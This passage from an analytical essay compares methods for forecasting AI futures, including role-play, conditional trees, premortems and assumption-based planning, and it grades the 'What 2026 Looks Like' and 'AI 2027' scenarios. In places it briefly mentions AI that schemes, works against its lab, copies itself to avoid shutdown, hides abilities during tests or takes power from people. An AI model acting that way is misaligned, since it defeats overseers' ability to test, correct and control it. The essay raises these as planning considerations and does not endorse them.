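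The role-playing groups were right far more often. In the nurses' dispute, where each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, 18 of 22 groups reached the real agreement. The overall results are averages over the six conflicts, based on 158 forecasts by 933 role-players, 207 by 290 people using unaided judgement, and 99 by the game theorists. Guessing at random would have been right 27% of the time.

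| | Role-playing | Game theorists | Unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six conflicts | 64% | 37% | 28% |
| The five with interaction between parties | 61% | 28% | 27% |
| Eight conflicts, later study | 62% | 31% | 32% |

The second row leaves out a case in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a dangerous product, with no opponent in the room. The averages imply that the game theorists predicted that case correctly more than 80% of the time. *Role Play Works* reports that they did about as well on the other five cases as students who guessed what would happen. The role-players' figure for those five comes from Knowledge at Wharton.

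The conflicts Green had picked may not have suited game theory, so in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) tested eight conflicts, five from earlier research and three new ones of types that game theorists prefer. The game theorists did no better.

Forecasters are often given the simpler advice to put themselves in the other person's shoes. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested this advice on nine conflicts. In the study, 27 naval postgraduate students made 101 forecasts and 103 second-year university students made 107, all after thinking through the roles without acting them out. Thinking through the roles didn't improve accuracy, while groups who had acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. This result is a concern for most scenario writers, because a team that writes "China would never accept this" on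 a whiteboard is doing role thinking.

Interaction may help because one person can't track how several people will react to one another's reactions. Playing a side also changes how people see the facts. In an experiment Green cites, people learned whether they would represent the complainant or the defendant and then read identical papers. The two groups disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. A student who plays a union leader for an hour seems to acquire some of this bias, which real negotiators have and onlookers lack.

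Still, nine conflicts is a small sample, however many students played them. J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the first study, and Armstrong was already an advocate of the method. Armstrong (2002) argues in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the design favoured the game theorists. They could choose which conflicts to forecast, and nine of the 21 skipped at least one of the original five. But ten of those who declined to take part objected that game theory didn't suit such problems or that the descriptions contained too little information.

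### Actors with no precedent

Like Green's conflicts, talks between two AI laboratories, or between Washington and Beijing, require a few people with a lot at stake to reach a decision. His results are a good reason to act out such talks instead of only thinking about them, but they don't justify expecting a tabletop exercise about 2030 to be right 60% of the time.

Green's participants read descriptions of past events, written by people who knew which facts mattered, and their list of possible decisions always included the real one. Nobody can write such a list for the first laboratory to discover that its AI is working against it. Players in an open-ended game have to invent the options, as they did with the lie detector, and they may all miss the decision that the laboratory would really make.

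Green's groups also forecast a single decision, whereas an AI exercise involves a series of them. The probabilities multiply, as they do in a written timeline, so a game that gets each decision right 64% of the time would get four in a row right only 17% of the time. Between decisions, the game master also has to rule on technical questions that Green's role-players never faced, such as how fast the AI improves.

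Choosing who plays each role is also difficult. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends that players be somewhat similar to the people they represent, though Green's evidence suggests that the match needn't be close. In the steel case he gave "natural leaders" the chairman's role in eight of the 17 groups, and they did no better than the rest. But the players and the executives they represented were all human, and nobody knows who resembles an AI more capable than any person. A language model could play the part, but present models may differ from their successors in the ways that matter, and a model that plays a scheming AI may simply be imitating stories in its training data.

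The designers' assumptions can also decide the outcome. Intelligence Rising puts rival states and companies into a race, so the trouble that racing causes in it is unsurprising. It is more informative that players in that position keep trying to make agreements. The coup in Kokotajlo's game followed from a ruling that reliable lie detectors were possible. With the opposite ruling, even if the players had been just as clever, there would have been no such coup and a much weaker treaty.

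Organisers can find out how much depends on such choices by rerunning the same situation with one of them changed. They could put the rival two years behind instead of two months, or have a different game master make the rulings. Time is the main obstacle. One player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, complained that both the AI Futures Project's game and a shorter one depended on quick decisions by an overworked game master. The first took more than six hours and the second an hour and a half, but the player thought the two were about equally instructive. If that is typical, an organiser with a free day could run four short games with different assumptions instead of one long one.

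## How do planners find the key events and hidden assumptions?

Players in a tabletop exercise find new events by surprising one another, and scenario writers can get some of the same effect by swapping drafts. In 2024 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Charlie Griffin organised a workshop where each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. The participants then formed groups of three and estimated how their own forecasts would change if they saw a colleague's scenario come true through a given stage. The forecasts covered the median date for superintelligence, the chance that AI would take power away from people, and the chance that the future would be good.

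Suppose Anna expects superintelligence in 2045 and Ben expects it in 2030. Anna reads Ben's scenario and asks how each stage would change her forecast. If the first stage came true, and AI agents did most office work, she would still say 2045. If the next stage also came true, and AI ran its own research without human help, she would say 2032. The remaining stages would hardly change her answer. Anna and Ben now know that they disagree mainly about whether AI can do research by itself, so they can focus on that question.

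The organisers used a simpler version at a conference later that year. Its template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, allows 35 minutes for the events up to the first AGI and 40 for what follows. Writers answer questions about who will build AGI first, how far behind the others will be, who will know about it soon afterwards and how, and whether anyone will steal the model. The question of how others find out is productive because nobody can see AGI from outside a data centre. The writer has to supply a leak, a spy or a briefing for the president, and each leads to different later events.

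Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in a feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, but they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it made people do something they had already wanted to do. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, ran a variant with a student group. He and a colleague dropped the probability questions about other participants' scenarios and thought the workshop was better for it. So the part best suited to finding a key event was also the less popular part, perhaps because conditional forecasts are hard work.

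### How much would an answer change?

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, built a procedure on forecasts of this kind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a conditional tree as a diagram of events that each make a final outcome more or less likely. Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000.

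They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. An interview took about an hour:

1. The interviewee estimates the chance of the final outcome and names the driving forces behind it.
2. The interviewee thinks of events that could happen by a given year, such as 2030, that are at least 10% likely and that would raise the estimate a lot.
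3. The interviewee picks the best event, adds detail, and gives a new estimate on the assumption that it has happened.
4. The interviewer repeats the second and third steps for two later years.

A team that included the interviewers then turned the answers into 75 questions whose outcomes anyone could check. One is about AI systems that shut people out of normal life. The answer is yes if, for example, such systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

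The researchers then ranked the questions by "value of information", or how far an answer would move a forecaster's estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 10%. A certain warning event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

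She can't expect the answer to raise her estimate on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. But she does expect her estimate to change, by 20 points one time in five and by 5 points otherwise, so the average size of the change, up or down, is 8 points.

The institute uses a more exact measure from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a change from an old probability p to a new one q, it is

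q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The move from 10% to 30% scores 0.154 and the move from 10% to 5% scores 0.017. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. Learning for certain whether the disaster will happen would score 0.325 by the same formula, which is the maximum. Learning whether the warning event happens therefore resolves, on average, 0.044/0.325 of her uncertainty, or about 14%.

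A more dramatic event can be worth far less. An event that would raise her estimate to 90%, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, resolves about 0.5% of her uncertainty. This matters in practice because McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events instead of more likely but less exciting ones.

Forecasters also struggled to give consistent probabilities. For example, someone might give the disaster a 10% chance but think that an event with a 20% chance would raise the risk to 60%. That implies a 12% chance of both happening, which is more than the 10% chance given to the disaster overall. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them.

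Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among the questions with an answer due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and meets an ineffectual response, resolved 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

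That is a big difference, but it comes from eight people who all thought extinction very unlikely. In a group that small, one person can lift a question to the top, and the question about elections ranked high partly because of a single enthusiast. A group of 11 worried experts also rated some of the questions, and they often disagreed with the superforecasters. For example, the superforecasters ranked a question about extinction-level pathogens fourth out of 13, and the experts ranked it twelfth. Whether an event is key depends on a person's beliefs, so a planner should ask more than one kind of expert.

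The shortlist may have missed good questions too. At that stage, colleagues who knew the experts' views stood in for them, and they predicted poorly which questions the experts would find informative. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues had included a question about AI systems that make purchases by themselves, picked at random from the bottom half of the list. The experts rated it second among the questions for 2030.

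A high score shows that people expect an event to change minds, not that it would. The researchers suggest asking the same forecasters again once the 2030 answers are known.

### Looking for the source of a disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for events that would bring two opposed groups closer together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried about AI and 11, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. The institute reported that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, while the typical worried participant spent 31.

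Neither group's estimates changed much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the other group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their changes had little to do with the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

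The participants proposed "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But an answer can change both sides' estimates without narrowing the gap between them, if both move in the same direction. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would narrow the median pair's 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

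It points out that if a single question could settle such a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The groups also differed mainly about the period after 2030. Both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Events before 2030 will probably not show a minister which group is right, so the minister needs a policy that makes sense under both views.

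Results like this are common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects of this kind, and they most often reported a deeper understanding of the problem, not a clear winner. Scholars who abandoned their projects might answer differently. For people who still disagree, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using the structure of the other person's reasoning with one's own probabilities. Ben could then see which of Anna's steps changes the answer most.

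You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in September 2025 a follow-up to an earlier forecasting tournament by the institute checked that tournament's short-term AI questions. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This account is secondhand, and the error about benchmarks doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction. But errors about early events carry over to the final estimate. If the warning event in the worked example has a 40% chance instead of 20%, the forecaster should put the chance of disaster at 15% instead of 10%, even before knowing whether the warning event will happen.

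The institute has also opened the exercise to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast the extinction question and the four indicators that were most informative in the study.

Planners shouldn't read these trees as causal diagrams, since the interviewers didn't ask for causes. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, both groups would have learned a lot from seeing their peers change their minds about AI risk, but persuading forecasters to worry less wouldn't make AI safer.

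### Rounds, backward steps and imagined failures

Older techniques involve less arithmetic. We can compare three of them using the example of the laboratory that plans to move its models to a more secure data centre by March 2028.

Delphi, which RAND developed during the Cold War, questions experts separately and anonymously, so nobody has to contradict the boss openly. The laboratory might ask a dozen security specialists when a foreign state will first be able to steal its best model, and why. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the specialists revise their estimates, and the organiser repeats this once or twice. The laboratory can use the resulting date to judge whether March 2028 is soon enough. But if six specialists say 2027 and six say 2035, the median is 2031, a year that nobody chose. The organiser should report the split, since the reasons for 2027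 may be what the laboratory needs to hear.

Backcasting starts from an end state and works backwards. Suppose the end state is that the models are in the new centre in March 2028. The equipment then has to pass its security tests by January 2028, so it has to arrive by October 2027. If delivery takes nine months, the key event is the laboratory's purchase order in January 2027. These dates are deadlines, not forecasts, and they depend on guesses about how long each step takes. Backcasting also doesn't show whether the end state is likely. *AI 2027* ran into this limit with its slowdown ending.

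In a premortem, the team imagines that its plan has already failed. The head of security might announce, for example, that it is April 2028 and spies have the model. Each person writes down possible reasons alone, and then they take turns reading one out until the group has a full list. One person might write that the spies copied the model during the move, and another that nobody wiped the old machines. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, describes a premortem for a military software project in which a man who had been silent said that the program wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. He already knew about the problem, but only felt free to raise it during the premortem.

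Advocates of the technique often cite a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and often misreport its result. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, explains that people in the study gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't show whether the extra ones were useful. Klein's 2007 article nevertheless describes the result as a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

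Better evidence came in 2016, when Gallop and Bischoff asked 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. They worked in teams of four to six and had 45 minutes. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding dangers that had surprised the planners of the real project. Scenario writers have a similar aim, but this was one experiment on one plan.

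In another experiment, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that people who imagine their own failure tend to blame things they can't control, such as bad luck. The laboratory's staff may therefore write much more about skilled foreign spies than about their own passwords. The head of security could counter this by also asking for a list of reasons that would be the team's own fault.

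### What a plan depends on

Premortems produce reasons for failure in no particular order. RAND's assumption-based planning is more systematic, and it starts from the plan itself. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, developed it for the US Army, which had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending trends. That made little sense after the Soviet Union collapsed. They decided to start from something the Army could know, namely what its present plans took to be true. The method has five steps:

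1. Identify the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
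5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure of an assumption.

In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". A team needs to check both whether an assumption is load-bearing and whether it is vulnerable, because it can be one without the other. A plan to regulate AI depends heavily on the courts still being open in 2030, but hardly anyone would call that assumption vulnerable. The assumption that the regulator will keep its present offices is vulnerable, but not much depends on it.

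Suppose a government adopts this rule: before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, a developer must give a public institute 30 days to test it. The law doesn't list its assumptions, but a planner can work some of them out:

| Load-bearing assumption | What could break it | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs produce dangerous models | Better methods make smaller models just as capable | A model below the threshold matches the previous year's best on the institute's tests |
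| The danger begins at release | Developers keep their strongest models for their own use | A developer uses a model internally for six months before submitting it |
| Tests reveal what a model can do | Models behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test | Outsiders find a dangerous ability that the institute missed |
| The law reaches the leading developers | Companies in other countries catch up | A foreign model that anyone can download leads on the institute's tests |

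If a plan assumes that the danger begins at release, a shaping action would be to shorten the test to ten days for developers who submit models early, so that they have less reason to hold models back. A hedging action would be to draft a law on internal use now and train inspectors who could work inside a company.

Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedges by inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has failed. In this case, the world might be one in 2029 where the most capable model has been running one company's research for ten months and no outsider has seen it. Planners then ask what the institute would wish it had done in 2026.

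The planners also have to make sure that a signpost is unambiguous and that nobody can fake it. A developer who dislikes the rule has a reason to hide how long it has been using a model. Several weak signs may be more reliable than one strong one. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Tetlock for clusters of forecasting questions that give early indications of which scenario is coming about. The institute could ask forecasters about all four signposts and use the value-of-information score to decide which to watch most closely. (Whether such warnings can also mislead is a question for later.)

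Planners who already have a set of scenarios can test assumptions against each one. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6*, a government training guide, describes an exercise in which each group takes one scenario and asks whether the most important assumptions would hold in it. An assumption that fails in three scenarios out of four deserves attention even if nobody knows which scenario is most likely.

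The evidence for assumption-based planning is thin. Dewar and colleagues admit that following one plan over time can't prove a method works without a competing plan to compare it with. They judged it a success because Army planners found it useful. RAND later applied it to counterterrorism. beSpacific's *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* describes that study as an attempt to identify the main trade-offs in an emotional debate. The method also needs a fairly mature plan, because a vague promise to make AI safe involves no hard choices and so leaves little to test.

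### The future people already have in mind

Some assumptions aren't in the plan because the people who wrote it never thought to question them. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues use the term "ghost scenario" for the planners' picture of the future, which is what the world would have to be like for the organisation's present strategy to make sense. They recommend finding it first and then writing scenarios that contradict it.

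Fazer, a Finnish food company, first asked questions about itself, such as what would happen if sales fell by more than 10%. These didn't stretch anyone's thinking much. Planners then interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions that they all agreed the business held, and narrowed the list to three or four with the management team. Many of the 15 were about raw materials. The company had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its own emissions, but one of the new scenarios described a world where efforts to cut emissions fail and the crops Fazer depends on suffer badly.

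Unum, a British insurer that sells benefits through employers, found its ghost scenario in strategy documents, board minutes and a survey of its executives. The executives mostly expected present trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. At a one-day workshop in February 2025, groups received cards with opposite claims, such as that AI creates highly skilled jobs and that it destroys jobs on a large scale. They had to map events that could plausibly lead to given outcomes by 2040, which is much like backcasting. The final scenarios varied the extent of government intervention and the effect of AI on the demand for workers. Unum's plans depend heavily on what it assumes about that demand, because the company is paid per employee.

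Two of the four authors work for the companies in question, and they report no comparison with other methods. They estimate that AI tools cut the time to produce the scenario texts and videos by 40–50%, but this does not show whether the resulting strategies were better.

To apply the method to the testing rule, a planner could ask officials to describe an ordinary day at the institute in 2030. They might say that a few big companies each submit a model or two a year, and that everyone knows about each one months ahead. The budget may be based on the same assumption, for example if it pays for only six tests a year. The planner then writes a scenario in which this assumption fails. Computing gets cheaper, so dozens of companies pass 10²⁷ operations. The institute can't keep up, testing takes five months instead of 30 days, and developers persuade legislators to let models through untested.

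None of the four rows in the table includes a queue. An analyst who read only the law could miss it, because the law doesn't specify how many models there will be. The officials' ordinary day, though, might not include a model that hides its abilities during a test. A team with a few days to spare should use both methods, since one starts from the law and the other from the officials.

### What nobody has thought of

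The techniques also differ in whether they give a scenario writer dates or causes, and a list of assumptions by itself contains neither.

| Technique | Dates? | Causes? | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-stage workshop | Yes | If the writer explains the events | Surprises outside each writer's best guess |
| Conditional trees | Deadlines, such as 2030 | Not necessarily | Events that interviewees think are under 10% likely |
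| Delphi | If the organiser asks for them | Only as experts' reasons | A lone expert's idea, if the summary leaves it out |
| Backcasting | Deadlines | Yes, as conditions for each step | End states that nobody chose |
| Premortem | No | Yes, as reasons for failure | Failures that the team would have to blame on itself |
| Assumption-based planning | No | Only what could break an assumption | Assumptions that everyone takes for facts |
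| Ghost scenario | No | Not until the team writes new scenarios | Beliefs that managers and documents don't reveal |

Everything in the last column depends on who takes part. If no participant has heard of a vulnerability in a certain chip, voting, ranking and working backwards won't put it on the list. Unum's organisers invited a public affairs firm and someone who had recently been an executive at a close competitor. The laboratory could easily take a similar precaution by inviting a former intelligence officer. The random question about AI purchases suggests that planners should also keep a few rejected ideas and show them to different people.

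Planners can also prepare for failures whose causes they haven't identified, because a hedge against one broken assumption often works against others. For example, if the law let the institute delay any release by two weeks, as long as it published its reasons, the institute could use that power against a model that hid its abilities, a foreign model on a local cloud service, or a danger that nobody had written down in 2026.

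## How well have dated AI scenarios matched events?

The period covered by *What 2026 looks like* has now passed, as has the first year and a half of *AI 2027*. Most people who check these scenarios ask whether events happened on time. Planners also need to know whether they happened in the predicted order and for the predicted reasons. A scenario can still be useful if its events happen a year late, as long as each one leads to the next.

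### Scoring the 2021 story

The fullest grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 story is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers the chapters for 2022 to 2024. The grader found 35 claims in them:

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

In total, 19 claims were right, nine partly right and seven wrong. (The post's totals list eight as partly right and six as wrong, which is an addition error.) The share of fully right claims falls from 78% to 50% to 44%, as one would expect when each chapter builds on guesses in the one before.

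The grader had no obvious stake in the story, but spent only about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after talking with Eli Lifland, who was then working on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The grader's impression was that specific technical claims had been more accurate than claims about society.

Other verdicts come from people closer to the work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. Alexander was launching a scenario he had helped to write, so he had a reason to praise its lead author's record. Kokotajlo reviewed his earlier story in a 2026 interview with Clara Collier and conceded a good deal.

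### Early, late and missing

Two of Alexander's exceptions happened earlier than in the story. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while in the story the two countries fight over chips in 2024. An AI called Cicero also learned to play the board game Diplomacy about as well as people in late 2022, three years ahead of the story. Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because its opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine.

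The story has the chip shortage easing in 2024 as new factories open, but nearly all of the factories ran behind schedule and the shortage got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo accepted that he was wrong about the factories but didn't accept the general lesson, since he had also written that AI wouldn't raise economic growth by 2026. He had also underestimated chatbot use. He expected hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and by his account there were already billions.

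AI propaganda did not spread on the scale Kokotajlo feared. In his scenario, technology companies use AI to censor and persuade, people who dislike the result build their own platforms, and by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West use separate sets of software. Something a little like this happened when Elon Musk bought Twitter and some users left for Bluesky, but Kokotajlo agreed that AI wasn't needed to cause that split. He thinks his mistake may have been assuming that technology companies would keep favouring the left in their moderation, when many stopped and some changed sides. He also says he could be wrong that there was less propaganda than he predicted, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

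The most instructive case is Kokotajlo's forecast of AI agents, which got the outcome right but the training method wrong. He expected agents that browse the web and work for long periods by about 2025, and they came. In his scenario, developers merge language models with game-playing programs by training the models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He also imagined assistants that play video games with their users, and says he should have worked out how much that would cost to run and how little it would earn.

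This makes Diplomacy a poor signpost. In the story, useful assistants arrive a year after the Diplomacy program, so a company relying on that interval would have seen Cicero in 2022 and expected useful assistants in 2023.

Kokotajlo predicted that companies would first have their chatbots flatly deny having feelings ("as a language model, I don't have feelings") and then move towards more interesting answers because customers preferred them. The denials did come first, and some companies did later move away from them. However, Collier pointed out that the developers of Claude and Grok seemed to have acted on their own convictions, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market.

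The order of the technical steps held up better. Kokotajlo describes the story as a sequence from models that predict text, to models that write it, to models that reason in notes to themselves, to agents. Each step makes the next one possible, so it would have been hard for them to happen in another order. The chip controls didn't depend on an earlier step in this way, and they came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT instead of after a boom in chatbots, as in the story.

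### Two-thirds speed

The main grading of *AI 2027* is a self-assessment, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The project wanted a single number for how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

Two of the 2025 predictions show how this works, using rough arithmetic that may differ from the team's own. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value six months after publication, about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also has the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction,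 reaching about $20 billion a year, against $18 billion in the scenario.

There were 15 such predictions, and seven of them were about computing power. The team therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, or "roughly 65%". A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The team's choice was sensible, since it thinks computing power is a weaker measure of progress than what AI can do with it. The choice also made the scenario look less accurate, so it doesn't look self-serving.

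The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 49 months, until about May 2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2030.

Some of the scores depend on which of the team's forecasts counts as the prediction. For example, METR measures the longest coding tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time. This length grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace if the prediction is the central run of the team's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times if it is the graph the team published, which contained an error.

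The lowest score was a pace of 17%, for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. For example, suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, but the team later decides that it rose from 1.05 to 1.2. Measured from the original starting point, the pace is zero, even though uplift rose half as much as in the scenario.

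The team judged most of the claims without numbers to be on schedule. For example, coding agents became useful before general assistants did, and both were unreliable. But the scenario puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the team thinks the real lead was two months at most. Some claims were also easy to get right. The team admits that the passage about companies training their models on a written specification was already true when the scenario came out.

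*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favorable. It put reality about a month behind the scenario, reporting that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That is 80% of the predicted pace, since four months' worth of progress took five months. But "everything" is an overstatement, because the best SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

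The AI Futures Project added a preliminary figure of 75% in July 2026 and settled on a range of 70–90% in August. Part of the change may come from how it calculated the figures. It had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, because it considered them old. It also dropped some predictions about computing power that had mostly been on pace, which would have had the opposite effect.

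The August review found two larger misses. The team had expected the public to care much more about AI by then, but the survey they had chosen showed no change, and they now wonder whether it was the wrong one. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to getting chips. The team saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario was about right on the gap between the countries, which it put at six months and which was about seven in reality.

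### Suddenly ahead

The evidence changed in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

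Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared this with their scenario. METR had guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. The scenario doesn't reach that point until five months later. Events therefore took 19 months to get as far as the scenario does in 24, a pace of about 1.26 on the earlier measure.

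Nine months earlier, the scenario had scored worst on AI's contribution to research. One measure covers software work and the other overall progress, but the reversal still surprised the authors. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration this large at less than 4%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave January 2030 as Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. By November, he and his colleagues all thought that an AI able to replace a company's best researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%.

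METR is independent of the scenario's authors, but it assessed one company and did not grade *AI 2027*. Readers also can't fully check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR, though not on this project, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft, so her opinion is not entirely independent.

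The writer Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite verdict, based on figures OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. In *AI 2027*'s trajectory, AI can by now complete tasks that take months, a length he says is too high by a factor of more than 100.

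Some of that gap arises because the scenario's figures are for tidy test problems, and it forecast worse performance on real work, as Naam acknowledges. Still, he is right that a factor of 100 is far more than the factor of ten people had expected. His figures don't refute METR's, because a tool that fails at most long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time on short ones. If both sets of figures are right, AI began to speed up research at least as early as the scenario predicted, but in a different way.

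The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain it. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to account for much of the acceleration.

### Date, order and cause

On the separate scores, revenue ran ahead of the scenario, while company valuations and test scores fell behind it. A single figure for pace would be accurate only if every event had shifted by the same proportion, which would also have kept events in the predicted order.

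| Claim | Date | Order | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China fight over chips, 2024 (2021 story) | Over a year early | Wrong: before the chatbot boom | The story gives no clear cause |
| AI plays Diplomacy like an expert, 2025 (2021 story) | Three years early | Right: still before useful agents | Wrong: games didn't produce the agents |
| Useful assistants, 2026 (2021 story) | About right | Right: after chatbots and written reasoning | Partly right: longer runs, but other training |
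| AI splits the internet by politics, by 2026 (2021 story) | Has not happened on that scale | Can't be judged | Wrong for the milder split that did occur |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Late: no sign by August 2026 | Probably wrong: now behind the research speedup | Can't yet be judged |
| AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, spring 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Five months early, on METR's estimate | Probably wrong: ahead of China's merger | Probably right, but disputed |
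| China steals a leading model, early 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence, end of 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Dated scenarios mostly got the order of events right where one technical step depended on another, but got it wrong where politics was involved. They were also more accurate about outcomes than about causes. In 2021, Kokotajlo knew roughly where the technology was going, but he was wrong in several places about how it would get there. A list of hits and misses would hide these errors because it would count his prediction about agents as a plain success.

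The most important causal claim in *AI 2027*, that AI will speed up its own development, now has some support. The claims that made the scenario famous come later in its timeline. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a statement such as "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

### How much is a hit worth?

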